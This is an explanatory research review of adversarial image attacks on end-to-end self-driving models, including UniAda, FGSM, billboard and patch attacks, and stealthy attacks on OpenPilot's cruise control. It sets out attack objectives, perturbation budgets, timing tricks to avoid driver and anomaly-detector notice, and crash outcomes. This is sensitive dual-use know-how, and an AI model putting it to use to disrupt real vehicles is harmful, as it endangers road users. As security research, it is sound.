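# Adversarial attacks that target the steering and speed of end-to-end driving models together

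## What does an end-to-end driving model output, and what is an attack on it?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor data, usually camera images, directly to driving commands or a planned path. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the images, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to push the model's output in a chosen direction. Most published attacks target only the steering angle, but newer ones target steering and speed together. For example, *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) computes a single faint pattern for each driving video to shift both commands in most frames.

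The older way to build a self-driving car is a modular pipeline, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, used one. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) credits such pipelines with predictable behaviour, since engineers define what each module passes to the next. But information is lost between modules. A perception module commonly reduces a moving object to a three-dimensional box, and whatever the box leaves out never reaches the planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes end-to-end driving as a response to this problem, with the whole system optimised for the final driving task. It also warns that the term is now used loosely. Many current systems keep maps, object lists or occupancy grids inside the network and still count as end-to-end,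 because training couples all these parts to the final plan.

An end-to-end model is one differentiable function from pixels to command, with no hand-written interface in between to interrupt the calculation of derivatives. An attacker can therefore calculate how sensitive the steering command is to each pixel.

### Steering, pedals and waypoints

The simplest models output only a steering angle. NVIDIA's 2016 DAVE-2 network, also known as PilotNet, is the standard example. It takes an image from a front camera and outputs a steering command, so an attack on it can change only that one number.

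Other models also control acceleration. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, trained a network with two outputs, a steering angle and an acceleration, where a negative acceleration means braking or driving backwards. Some later models split the acceleration output into separate throttle and brake commands. In either case, the model outputs an acceleration command for one frame, not the car's speed. Half throttle hardly changes a car's speed in a tenth of a second but changes it a great deal over ten seconds, by an amount that depends on the vehicle, the slope and the initial speed.

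The third kind of output is a list of waypoints, which are planned future positions of the car. They are usually a fixed number of (x, y) points in the car's own coordinates, evenly spaced in time, as in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019). Because the time step is constant, the distance between two points encodes a speed. A separate controller turns the points into commands. In *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2022), Wu, Yan and colleagues do this by computing the vector from each waypoint to the next. The lengths of the vectors give the desired speed, which one PID controller (a feedback rule that reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change) uses to set throttle and brake. Another PID controller uses the directions to set the steering. If the points are half a second and 5 metres apart,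 the desired speed is 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. An attack that pulls the points together to 2.5 metres apart halves the desired speed to 18 km/h, and an attack that swings them sideways changes the steering.

Waypoints have become the more common output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists nine open-source driving systems from the public leaderboard of CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Six of them predict waypoints, including both systems from 2023. Some of these systems also have rules that can override the network. For example, if the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, the system steers by the GPS target instead.

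### CILR, CILRS and MotionTransformer

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on three models, all of which output numbers directly rather than waypoints.

CILR and CILRS build on conditional imitation learning, a method from 2017. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert driver. This is difficult at junctions, where the same camera image can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues therefore gave the network an additional input, a navigation command such as "turn right at the next intersection". In the branched version of their design, the command selects which output branch the network uses.

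Two years later, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the design with a deeper image network, the 34-layer ResNet34. The model takes a camera image of 200 by 88 pixels, the car's measured speed and the navigation command. The image network condenses the picture into 512 numbers, a small separate network turns the measured speed into 128 more, and further layers merge the two and produce the driving commands. The model needs the measured speed to learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

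The speed input can also leave the car permanently stuck at a red light. Stopped cars in the training data mostly stay stopped, so the network learns to associate low speed with no throttle. To counter this, CILRS has an additional output that estimates the car's current speed from the image features, which forces those features to carry information about motion. CILR is the same model without that output. The speed estimate is a training aid, and an attack on speed tries to change the separate acceleration output.

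In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, Oinar and Kim (2022) present MotionTransformer, which they built for a steering-prediction challenge that the online school Udacity had set on real road footage. The model predicts the car's steering angle and velocity from a short sequence of camera frames and optical flow images, which encode how far and in which direction things appear to move between frames. Each of these two streams has its own 18-layer ResNet, and a transformer encoder (a network that learns how much weight to give each frame) combines them.

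Zhang and colleagues used MotionTransformer's published weights and report its second output as "acceleration", although Oinar and Kim trained that output to predict speed, as a side task to steering. A speed estimate doesn't affect the throttle until a controller acts on it, so the "acceleration" column reports a different quantity for MotionTransformer than for the CILR pair.

In all three cases the attack changes only the camera image. CILR and CILRS still receive the correct speed and navigation command, and MotionTransformer still receives clean optical flow. An attacker who could also alter those inputs would have more ways to influence the model's output.

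### Attacking a number instead of a label

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers, where the goal is easy to state: make the network call a 3 a 7. A driving model is a regression model, which outputs a number on a continuous scale. Zhang and colleagues define the attack as a search for a perturbation τ that solves

maximise |m(x + τ) − m(x)|, subject to ‖τ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, m(x) is the model's output for it, and ε is the budget. With the norm usually chosen, the budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Zhang and colleagues use budgets of 2 and 5, or about 1 and 2 per cent of the full range. The formula measures the change against the model's own output on the clean image, and the human driver's action does not appear in it. An attacker who cares about the direction drops the absolute value and asks for a change with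 a particular sign: right or left, faster or slower. UniAda's loss is an exponential function of this signed difference.

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or doesn't, so success is easy to define. Regression models have no equivalent test, because almost any change to the image moves the output a little. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing a steering value from 1.00 to 0.99 will typically count as a failed attack, because nobody would notice the effect on the road. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold for success. Wu, Yunas and colleagues require a deviation larger than the average that random noise causes. Zhang and colleagues set four thresholds in advance for each output, including 3.5° for steering, and report the share of frames that exceed each one. Neither choice follows from the physics of driving. A steering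 error of 3.5° is a nuisance in a car park and quite possibly a crash on a motorway, and any attack can have a high success rate if the threshold is low enough.

### A model with three pixels

The standard way to compute a perturbation quickly is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Its formula is

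τ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the quantity the attacker wants to increase and ∇ₓJ is its gradient, the list of sensitivities of J to each pixel. Against a classifier J is the training loss. Against a steering model, Wu, Yunas and colleagues simply let J be the steering output itself for an attack to the right, and its negative for an attack to the left.

A made-up linear model shows what the formula does. Let the image have three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 50, and let the two outputs be

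steering = 0.4x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ (in degrees, positive to the right)

throttle = 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.3x₃ (in per cent)

On the clean image, the model outputs a steering angle of 0° and a throttle of 20 per cent. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 2. For a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so an attack that steers the car to the right raises the first and third pixels by 2 and lowers the second by 2. Only the signs of the weights matter, because each pixel can change by the full 2 regardless of the others.

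| Attacker's aim | Change to the pixels | Change in steering | Change in throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2, −2, +2 | +1.6° | −0.4 points |
| Faster | +2, +2, −2 | 0° | +1.2 points |
| Right and faster (sum of both outputs) | +2, −2, −2 | +1.2° | +0.8 points |

The attack on steering alone also slows this car slightly. The combined attack follows the gradient of the two outputs added together. It moves both in the intended direction, but each by less than an attack on that output alone would. Brightening the first pixel helps both aims. For each of the other two pixels, a change that helps one aim hurts the other, so the combined attack favors the output with the larger weight on that pixel, which is steering for the second pixel and throttle for the third.

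The 1.6° shift is small, but the toy example has only three pixels. CILRS takes an image of 200 × 88 pixels in three colours, or 52,800 numbers. If each had a weight of only 0.0002° per brightness level, changing every number by 2 levels in the direction set by the sign of its weight would shift the steering by about 21°. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the steering by about 0.1°. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for small changes to add up in this way, and measurements on DAVE-2 are consistent with this. Wu, Yunas and colleagues found that, at a budget of 1, random noise moved the steering by 0.002 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while FGSM moved it by 0.478, about 240 times as much.

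On a strictly linear model, one step of FGSM is already the best possible attack because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a real network, the gradient changes as the pixels change. Suppose that the third pixel's steering weight is +0.1 until the pixel has risen by one level, and −0.3 from there on. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it raises the pixel by the full 2 levels, and the total steering change is 1.2°. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With four steps of half a level, the first two pixels still reach their limits, the third alternates between half a level and one level up and finishes at one level, and the total is 1.5°. After every step, the attacker clips the perturbation to the budget and the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255. UniAda is an iterative attack of this type, and Zhang and colleagues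 compare it with FGSM and other methods.

### Access, reach and the test

The attacker needs the model's architecture and weights to compute these gradients. Researchers call this white-box access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which makes the search less efficient. An attacker with white-box access to the network may still not know how the rest of the car works. For example, Wong and colleagues assume an attacker who has downloaded a public model's weights but knows nothing about the controllers and rules behind it.

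FGSM as described needs a new perturbation for every image, so the attacker has to compute a gradient several times a second while the car is driving. A universal perturbation avoids this because the attacker computes one pattern in advance from recorded images and adds it unchanged to every image, aiming to exceed the threshold on most of them. This attack is weaker. At a budget of 1, the universal perturbation of Wu, Yunas and colleagues shifted the steering by 0.111, compared with 0.478 for the image-by-image attack, and raising the budget to 8 increased the shift only to 0.128. "Universal" can also mean only the frames of one driving video, as it does in UniAda, where the videos that Zhang and colleagues list have between 15 and 66 frames.

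Both kinds of perturbation change the whole digital image, so the attacker needs access to the image between the camera and the model. A patch does not require this access because it is a printed pattern that the attacker places in the scene, on a road surface, a sign or a building, where the camera records it. A patch is confined to a small part of the image but may change the pixels there as much as printing allows. Wong and colleagues do not try to hide theirs, on the grounds that no human is watching the road.

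Researchers can test an attack in two ways. An open-loop test, which many attack papers call an offline attack, uses recorded images. The model's output for one frame has no effect on the next, because the recording follows the original driver's route. UniAda's tests are of this type. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a simulated or real car and so determines what the camera records next. The car may drift further off with each frame, or the model may steer it back to the centre. Guan and colleagues stress that open-loop scores cannot measure recovery from a model's own mistakes. Similarly, a deviation of 20° on a recorded frame doesn't show whether the car would have left its lane.

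## Why have attacks concentrated on the steering angle?

Attacks have concentrated on steering mainly because most of the models under attack had no other output. NVIDIA's 2016 network, which many others copied, predicted only steering, as did the entries to a public competition that Udacity ran that year. Attackers took most of their targets from these two sources. This explains most of the attacks up to 2021. However, a model with an acceleration output had existed since 2017, and an early attack on it still targeted only steering.

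### Models with one output

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained DAVE-2 on single video frames, each paired with the human driver's steering command at that moment. The network's only output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The inverse avoids an infinite value on a straight road and changes smoothly through zero from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. The drivers also braked and accelerated during the roughly 72 hours of recordings, but Bojarski and colleagues trained the network only on steering. They presented this as a strength, because the network had learned to detect the outline of a road from that signal alone.

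Researchers were training driving models to steer before DAVE-2. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes two predecessors, ALVINN from 1989 and the small radio-controlled car DAVE, that also learned from front-view images paired with a human's steering commands. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) credits NVIDIA with making the approach popular and lists several similar networks.

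Entrants in Udacity's competition had to predict the steering angle using only images from the car's centre camera, according to *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019). Some of the entries, such as Epoch and Rambo, became standard test models alongside DAVE-2. Five of the steering attacks described below, from DeepXplore in 2017 to Wu and colleagues' in 2021, used DAVE-2, a variant of it or one of these entries. Each of the five papers names its targets, so the cause of their focus on steering is documented. That cause doesn't explain a 2019 attack using a video billboard, also described below, because its target had a speed output as well.

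A lack of suitable data is a weaker explanation. Udacity limited its competition to predicting steering angles, which came with the images. But the recordings must also have contained speed, because Oinar and Kim later used Udacity's footage to train MotionTransformer, which predicts both.

Another possible cause is that a single image can show which way the road bends but not how quickly the gap to the car ahead is closing. Models that also output acceleration or speed tend to receive extra information about motion. For example, CILRS receives the car's measured speed, and MotionTransformer receives optical flow. Steering was therefore probably the natural first task for a network that sees one frame at a time. Single-frame input can't fully explain the focus on steering, though. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt three steering networks to take 20 frames at once, which do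 show motion, but kept steering as the only output.

### An error that is easy to score

Bojarski and colleagues tested DAVE-2 on recorded drives, in a simulator that shifted and rotated each frame to approximate the view from the virtual car's position. Whenever the car was more than a metre from the lane's centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. Each intervention counted as six seconds, so ten of them in 600 seconds gave a score of 90 per cent. The score didn't include speed, and the method would have tested it poorly. Software can warp a recorded frame to show the road from half a metre further left, but to show what a faster car would have met, it would also have to work out where all the other vehicles should be.

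Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepBillboard*, took over the one-metre rule for their attack and turned it into a formula:

distance off track = v · i · sin(α′ − α)

Here v is the car's speed, i is the time between two steering decisions, α is the correct steering angle and α′ is the misled one. At 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second) and with 0.2 seconds between decisions, an error of 16.24° puts the car one metre off track. The formula is crude because it assumes the car immediately travels in the direction of the steering error, but it gives a threshold based roughly on how far the car strays from its path.

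Zhou and colleagues scored their billboard attack by steering error alone, reasoning that an attacker usually can't control the speed of a passing car. This makes sense for the models they targeted, which had no throttle output. But if a model sets its own speed from the same camera image, the billboard might change the speed too.

A lane departure is also an obvious failure, whereas driving 10 km/h faster than intended may be harmless or may cause a collision, depending on the speed limit, the bend ahead and the distance to the next car. This plausibly made speed a less attractive target, but that is an inference.

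### The attacks, from DeepXplore to DeepManeuver

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) looks for bugs in general rather than a particular steering error. It searches for images on which several networks that do the same job disagree. If one network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image by hand. The search starts from a real photograph and follows the gradient of a weighted sum of two terms, one rewarding disagreement between the networks and the other rewarding the activation of a neuron that no earlier test image had activated.

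For road images, Pei and colleagues allowed only changes that imitate real conditions: a darker or brighter picture, one covered rectangle, or several tiny black rectangles that look like dirt on the lens. With 2,000 starting images per run, they found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that caused disagreement for three variants of DAVE-2. In one example, slightly darkening the picture makes the network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The counts don't show how far the steering moved, and the attacker doesn't choose the direction. But the method optimised a weighted sum of two aims years before UniAda did this for steering and acceleration, so the lack of a technique is unlikely to explain why attacks on speed came late.

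Chernikova and colleagues assumed an attacker who has taken over one of the small computers inside the car. The car's internal network doesn't authenticate messages, so the attacker can send altered images as if they came from the camera. In one version of the attack, the model only had to choose between left, straight and right, and the researchers tried to force both wrong answers for each of 300 images. Every attempt against the Epoch network succeeded with a perturbation of size 0.82, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in brightness, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Spread over an image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, that is about one brightness level out of 255 per value, too small a change to see.

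The corresponding figure for attacks on the DAVE-2 type of network was 121.01. Taken literally, this means a typical change of about 139 levels out of 255, which would badly distort the image. But the sample images look like darker versions of the originals, so the figure may be on a different scale. The claim that tiny changes are enough is therefore much better supported for Epoch than for DAVE-2.

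Their other attack, also on Epoch, targeted the steering angle by maximising the squared error. On 100 images, the largest increase was by a factor of 69, but the median was only 2.4. In the example they show, the steering moves from −4.25° to −2.25°. Squared error is the same for mistakes to the left and right, so this attacker can't choose which way the car goes. The attack on the three-way choice took about 5 seconds per image for Epoch and 25 for the larger network, far too long for an attacker who must alter each frame as it arrives.

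DeepBillboard moved the attack from the car to a roadside billboard. Zhou and colleagues first recorded a plain billboard while driving past it at 10 miles per hour. For each frame, their program found the billboard pixels that most influenced the steering and changed only those, to limit how much a change that helped in one frame would weaken the attack in others. It kept a change if the total steering error over all frames went up, and occasionally even if it didn't, to avoid getting stuck. It also penalised colours that a printer can't produce. The researchers printed the result, pasted it on the billboard and drove past again at 20 miles per hour. At that speed, their formula gave a danger threshold of 19.8°.

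| Weather | Billboard pushes | Average steering error | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny | right | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk | left | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | right | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy | left | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | right | 11.37° | 26% |

The headline figure of 26.44° is the best of six results, which average 12.6°. When Zhou and colleagues inserted the billboard digitally into existing videos, the average error reached 41.93° in the best case. In all of these tests, a person drove the car, and the network computed afterwards how it would have steered on each frame. So the driver chose the car's speed, and the attack didn't change its path.

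Kong and colleagues designed PhysGAN to produce a sign that nobody would notice. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates the sign and another is trained to distinguish it from the original, so the sign gradually becomes hard to tell from the original. An additional term in the loss rewards steering error, and the exponential form of UniAda's loss is taken from this term. In the physical test, they pasted altered Apple and McDonald's advertisements on a roadside board and recorded 20 frames of each while driving past.

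The 19.17° steering error that Kong and colleagues report for PhysGAN comes from the single worst frame, the last one with the McDonald's sign. They describe it as the largest change in average steering, but in their frame-by-frame results the error averaged over the 20 frames was about 4.8° for that sign and 7.2° for the Apple sign. The error was largest near the end of each recording, when the sign filled more of the picture. The 21.85° that they give for their digital tests is also the largest error in any frame.

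The PhysGAN paper also describes a rough attempt at a closed-loop test. The experimenters fixed the speed at 5 miles per hour, and a human driver steered by hand according to the errors the attack caused, with one second of driving for each frame. With the PhysGAN sign, the car drifted 1.5 metres from its path and reached the kerb after 10 seconds. With a sign from an older method, it drifted 1.09 metres and never reached the kerb.

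Wu and colleagues attacked DAVE-2 while it drove a car in Udacity's simulator. The steering changes mentioned earlier, 0.478 for perturbations computed for each frame and 0.111 for a universal one, are averages over 800 attacks. The frame-by-frame attack sent the car off the road within seconds. The attack ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor, so the slowness of Chernikova and colleagues' method is not an obstacle for attacks in general.

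The universal perturbation was hardly more effective with larger budgets, perhaps because of how it was trained. The training procedure changes the pattern only when the steering on a frame has the wrong sign for the attack, and it stops as soon as the sign flips. Turning a slight left into a slight right is enough, so a larger budget does little to produce a sharper turn. The 0.111 figure may therefore understate what a universal perturbation can do.

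DeepManeuver is the most recent steering attack that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, and they call it the state of the art. They describe it as using gradients to compute a patch for a chosen surface, such as a billboard, that consistently pushes the steering left or right over a sequence of frames. Its original tests took place only in a simulator. It attacks only steering, although researchers had already been publishing models with an acceleration output for years. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) also aimed to maximise the steering angle.

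### Was UniAda the first attack on both controls?

Zhang and colleagues write that no earlier work had used image inputs alone to cause errors in both steering and acceleration. They also claim, more narrowly, to be the first to attack several outputs of an end-to-end driving model offline with an imperceptible perturbation that works across images. Both claims concern the literature up to 2024, when the paper first appeared in a journal.

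The closest candidate for an earlier attack on both steering and speed is *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019). It attacked the conditional imitation learning network of Codevilla and colleagues, which outputs steering and speed commands and was the predecessor of CILR and CILRS. A camera on the billboard estimates the position of the approaching car, and the screen shows an image computed for that position. The image is updated as the car responds and its position changes. Patel and colleagues write in their introduction that the video makes the vehicle's speed and heading change as the attacker wishes. If so, this attack on both preceded UniAda by five years.

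Their loss function tells a different story. For one camera image it is

L(M) = E |N(T(f(C, M))) − s| + R(M)

M is the picture on the billboard, C is the camera image, and f pastes M into C where the billboard would appear from the car's position. T is a random change in lighting, blur or position, and E is the average over such changes, which makes the picture work under varied conditions. R penalises grainy pictures. Patel and colleagues define N as the network's steering angle and s as the steering angle that the attacker wants. The version for several positions sums this expression over all of them. Neither version includes the speed command.

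The results match the loss. In one scenario, the video makes a car that is driving straight turn abruptly into the wrong lane. When the researchers replayed the same video in heavy rain and traffic, the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In the other, a still image makes the car drive straight on instead of turning right. Patel and colleagues plot the car's path and steering commands for these cases, but not its speed.

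They probably left speed out because they wanted the car to follow a particular path, though this is again an inference. At each step, the attacker works out which steering angle would keep the car on that path, and the car can follow much the same curve at 20 or 30 km/h. Speed matters when the attacker also cares about when the car arrives somewhere.

So this comparison doesn't contradict UniAda's broad claim if the claim means that no earlier attack included both controls in its objective, but the claim is less certain if it means that no earlier attack disturbed both. In the model that Patel and colleagues attacked, steering and speed depend on the same image features, so their billboard very likely changed the speed command as well, by an unknown amount. The billboard doesn't contradict UniAda's narrower claim, because a billboard is plainly visible.

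Even so, extending an attack from steering to both steering and speed is not a large step. Earlier work had mainly just not chosen to target speed. As a baseline for UniAda, Zhang and colleagues adapted FGSM to attack both controls simply by using a loss that weights them equally.

### What a steering result leaves open

The steering error fully describes an attack's effect on the output of a network that only steers, but it omits the effect on acceleration when the network controls that too. An attack computed for steering alone still changes the acceleration output, as in the three-pixel example. In a real network, this side effect could raise or lower the acceleration output and could vary from frame to frame.

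An attack's effect on speed changes how dangerous a steering error is. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, a steering error of 16.24° takes a car one metre off track in 0.2 seconds at 40 miles per hour, but only half a metre at 20. An attack that happened to make the car brake would leave it more time to recover, while one that made it accelerate would leave it less. In CILRS, the changed speed would also affect the next decision, because the model takes speed as an input.

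A steering result also can't show whether an attacker could choose both steering and acceleration. If the two aims conflict on many pixels, a pattern that shifts the steering by 20° when optimized for steering alone might shift it much less when it must also raise the throttle. If the network uses different parts of the image for steering and acceleration, the pattern might lose almost none of its effect. Only a test that records both outputs can distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepBillboard and DeepManeuver on models with both outputs, so they could have measured how a steering-only attack affects acceleration, but they report only the steering for these two methods.

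## What can an attacker make a car do by changing its speed?

An attacker who changes a car's speed can make it accelerate when it should hold its speed, fail to brake for an obstacle, brake for no reason, or enter a bend too fast. Each of these is dangerous only in certain situations. Extra throttle may do no harm on an empty, straight road but probably causes a crash five metres behind another car. The danger of a steering error depends less on the situation, because a car that keeps turning the wrong way soon leaves its lane on almost any road. The two errors can also make each other worse, since a faster car drifts sideways more quickly and takes longer to stop.

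### Four kinds of speed error

A car that accelerates when it should hold its speed may hit the vehicle ahead, but only if that vehicle is slower and the gap is short. In one of UniAda's simulated clips, the car follows a blue car along a straight road, which is close to this case. On CILRS, the attack raised the acceleration output by an average of 22.6 km/h. Zhang and colleagues converted the output to km/h, so this isn't a speed that any car reached.

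Failing to brake is dangerous when a pedestrian, a red light or a stopped car is within braking distance. In six of UniAda's seven simulated clips, the car stops for one of these while the attack pushes the model to go faster. The average change on CILRS was 22.9 km/h in the pedestrian clip and 26.3 km/h in the red-light clip. Because the attack has to cancel the braking before it can add throttle, these averages don't show whether the model switched to throttle or just braked less hard, though either could be enough to hit the pedestrian.

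Even a brief detection failure can lead to a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines what happens when the car ahead briefly disappears from a driving system's list of detected objects. On the highway, when the car disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. This was partly because the controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the gap shrank to less than a metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent normally. The attack targets LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, but late braking has the same effect whichever sensor causes it.

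Braking without cause is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is close behind. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors to make a LiDAR report an obstacle that isn't there. Every successful attack triggered an obstacle stop. Some stops were violent enough that a following car would probably have hit the vehicle, and in one case the car stopped well before an intersection for no visible reason. Wong and colleagues used images instead, stopping cars in the CARLA simulator with digitally inserted patches.

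A car that enters a bend too fast can leave its lane even if its steering command is correct. CILR and CILRS learned from an automated driver that, according to Codevilla and colleagues, keeps to 35 km/h on straight roads and slows to about 15 km/h in turns. The sideways acceleration in a turn is the speed squared divided by the turn's radius. For a 10-metre radius, this is 1.7 m/s² at 15 km/h but 9.5 m/s² at 35 km/h. Tyres on a dry road can provide roughly 8 m/s², so the faster car would run wide.

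Speed in curves can contribute to a collision even without an attack. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports a collision involving a car run by OpenPilot, open-source software that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. OpenPilot hadn't slowed down before a curve, and when the vehicle ahead braked abruptly there, the car had too little distance left to stop, despite a collision warning.

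Three of UniAda's real-road test clips show a car turning. But Zhang and colleagues set the attack direction to "faster" in all of their experiments, so their results don't show whether UniAda could make a car brake without cause. *Off the Rails* (2026), a later attack on a different type of model, has separate loss terms for reckless forward motion and for sudden braking.

### How quickly each error becomes dangerous

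In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) measured how long a wrong command takes to become dangerous. They altered OpenPilot's commands directly while it drove in the CARLA simulator, so their results show what a wrong command does, but not whether an altered image could produce it.

The simulated car cruised at 60 miles per hour (27 metres per second) towards a slower car, and the attack began only when the situation was dangerous. It made the car accelerate only when the car was faster than the one ahead and its headway time (the distance to the car ahead divided by its own speed) was below a limit of 2 to 3 seconds. It made the car brake only when the headway time was above that limit, the car wasn't closing in on the one ahead, and its speed was above a threshold of between 20 and 35 miles per hour. It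 steered the car out of the lane only when the car was within 10 centimetres of the lane's edge.

All commands stayed within OpenPilot's safety limits, which allow 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. The researchers ran each type of attack 240 times, with a simulated driver who could intervene. They counted a hazard when the car got too close to the one ahead, stopped with nothing in front of it, or left its lane.

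| Altered command | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 67% | 67% | 5.0 s |
| Brake | 96% | 0% | 2.8 s |
| Steer left | 38% | 0.4% | 1.3 s |
| Steer right | 100% | 100% | 1.4 s |
| Accelerate and steer | 100% | 100% | 1.5 s |
| Brake and steer | 100% | 0% | 2.8 s |

Steering errors became dangerous much sooner than acceleration did. The researchers assumed a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, which is too slow for a hazard that arrives after 1.4 seconds. Acceleration takes longer to become dangerous because the extra distance builds up slowly. At 2 m/s², a car gains 1 metre in the first second and 25 metres in five seconds. Steering left was less harmful than steering right because the car started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail on a road that curved left.

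The test design probably explains why braking caused no accidents. The scenarios specify how a car ahead behaves but mention no car following close behind, so there may have been nothing to hit the braking car. Another result from the same study suggests that sudden stops can be dangerous. When the attack used larger acceleration commands, the simulated driver's hard braking prevented the original hazard in 200 of 240 runs but created a new one in 160. For example, the car sometimes stopped in the middle of a lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

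### Making the car ahead look further away

Three years later, the same group caused unsafe acceleration by altering only the camera image. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A neural network estimates that vehicle's distance and relative speed from the camera image. A planner uses the estimates to choose a speed, and a controller converts that speed into throttle or brake.

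The attack makes the network overestimate the distance to the car ahead. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind another, its headway is 2 seconds. If the network estimates the distance as 55 metres, the headway appears to be 2.75 seconds, so the planner may let the car speed up when it should slow down. According to Zhou and colleagues, making the network less certain that there is a car ahead would not be enough, because it doesn't change how the cruise control behaves.

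To find the right change to the image, the attack minimises

−∇g(d) + λ‖Δ‖

where g(d) is a smooth curve fitted to the network's distance estimates, ∇g(d) is its slope, and Δ is the change to the image. The first term makes the estimated distance shrink more slowly, or even grow, as the car approaches. The researchers chose the slope over the distance itself because a sudden jump in distance might alert an anomaly detector. The second term keeps the change faint, with the weight λ setting how much faintness counts.

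The attack alters only the pixels within the outline of the vehicle ahead that most influence the distance estimate. It has 50 milliseconds per frame, too little time to compute a new pattern from scratch, so it reuses the pattern from the previous frame, moving and enlarging it as the vehicle fills more of the picture. The largest change to any pixel was about 4 brightness levels out of 255, similar to UniAda's limits of 2 and 5. Unlike UniAda, this attack has to keep computing while the car drives.

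As in the 2022 study, the attack started only when the car was faster than the one ahead and its headway was below the safe limit. In the simulations, the car started 75 metres behind the other vehicle at 60 miles per hour, a headway of 2.8 seconds. With a limit of 2.5 seconds, the attack could start once the gap shrank to 67 metres.

Without any safety interventions, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision. When the researchers computed the pattern the same way but chose the start time and duration at random, the success rate fell to 3.5 per cent. Random changes to the image at well-chosen moments worked in only 0.7 per cent of runs, so the attack needed both good timing and a computed pattern. An attacker with a universal perturbation could leave it on all the time to be sure of covering the dangerous moments, but it would then also change the car's speed at harmless moments, when a passenger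 might notice and take over.

The researchers then added safety interventions: limits on the commands, emergency braking, and a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. The attack still succeeded in 82.6 per cent of runs when emergency braking was off or used the same compromised camera, and in 48.7 per cent when emergency braking had its own camera. These figures depend heavily on how observant the driver is. By default, the driver noticed the altered image only if the average change exceeded 15 per cent. The success rate fell to 20.4 per cent with a threshold of 1 per cent, and to zero with a threshold of 0.5 per cent.

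The group also tested the attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 metres behind another car, the attack increased the estimated distance by an average of 16.2 metres. In the simulations, errors of more than 10 metres had been enough to cause sudden acceleration. To test the attack with the Lexus moving, the researchers built a dummy car from plastic pipe, put a photograph of a car's rear on it and moved it with two small robots. The Lexus approached it from 50 metres away with its cruise speed set to 28 miles per hour. It hit the dummy when under attack, but otherwise slowed to about 5 miles per hour and followed at a safe distance.

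This is strong evidence that a faint change to the image can cause a crash by altering only the car's speed. However, the simulations covered only a fast car approaching a slower one, so the 100 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. OpenPilot's cruise control also relies on an explicit distance estimate, which gives the attacker a clear target. CILRS has no such output, so an attack on it has to change the acceleration command directly.

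### Why speed depends on more than the image

CILR and CILRS take the car's measured speed as an input, which could weaken an attack on speed. Their training driver kept to 35 km/h on straight roads, so if an altered image makes the car go faster than that, the model may respond to the higher measured speed by easing off the throttle. An open-loop test can't show this effect, because the measured speed comes from the recording and doesn't change with the model's output.

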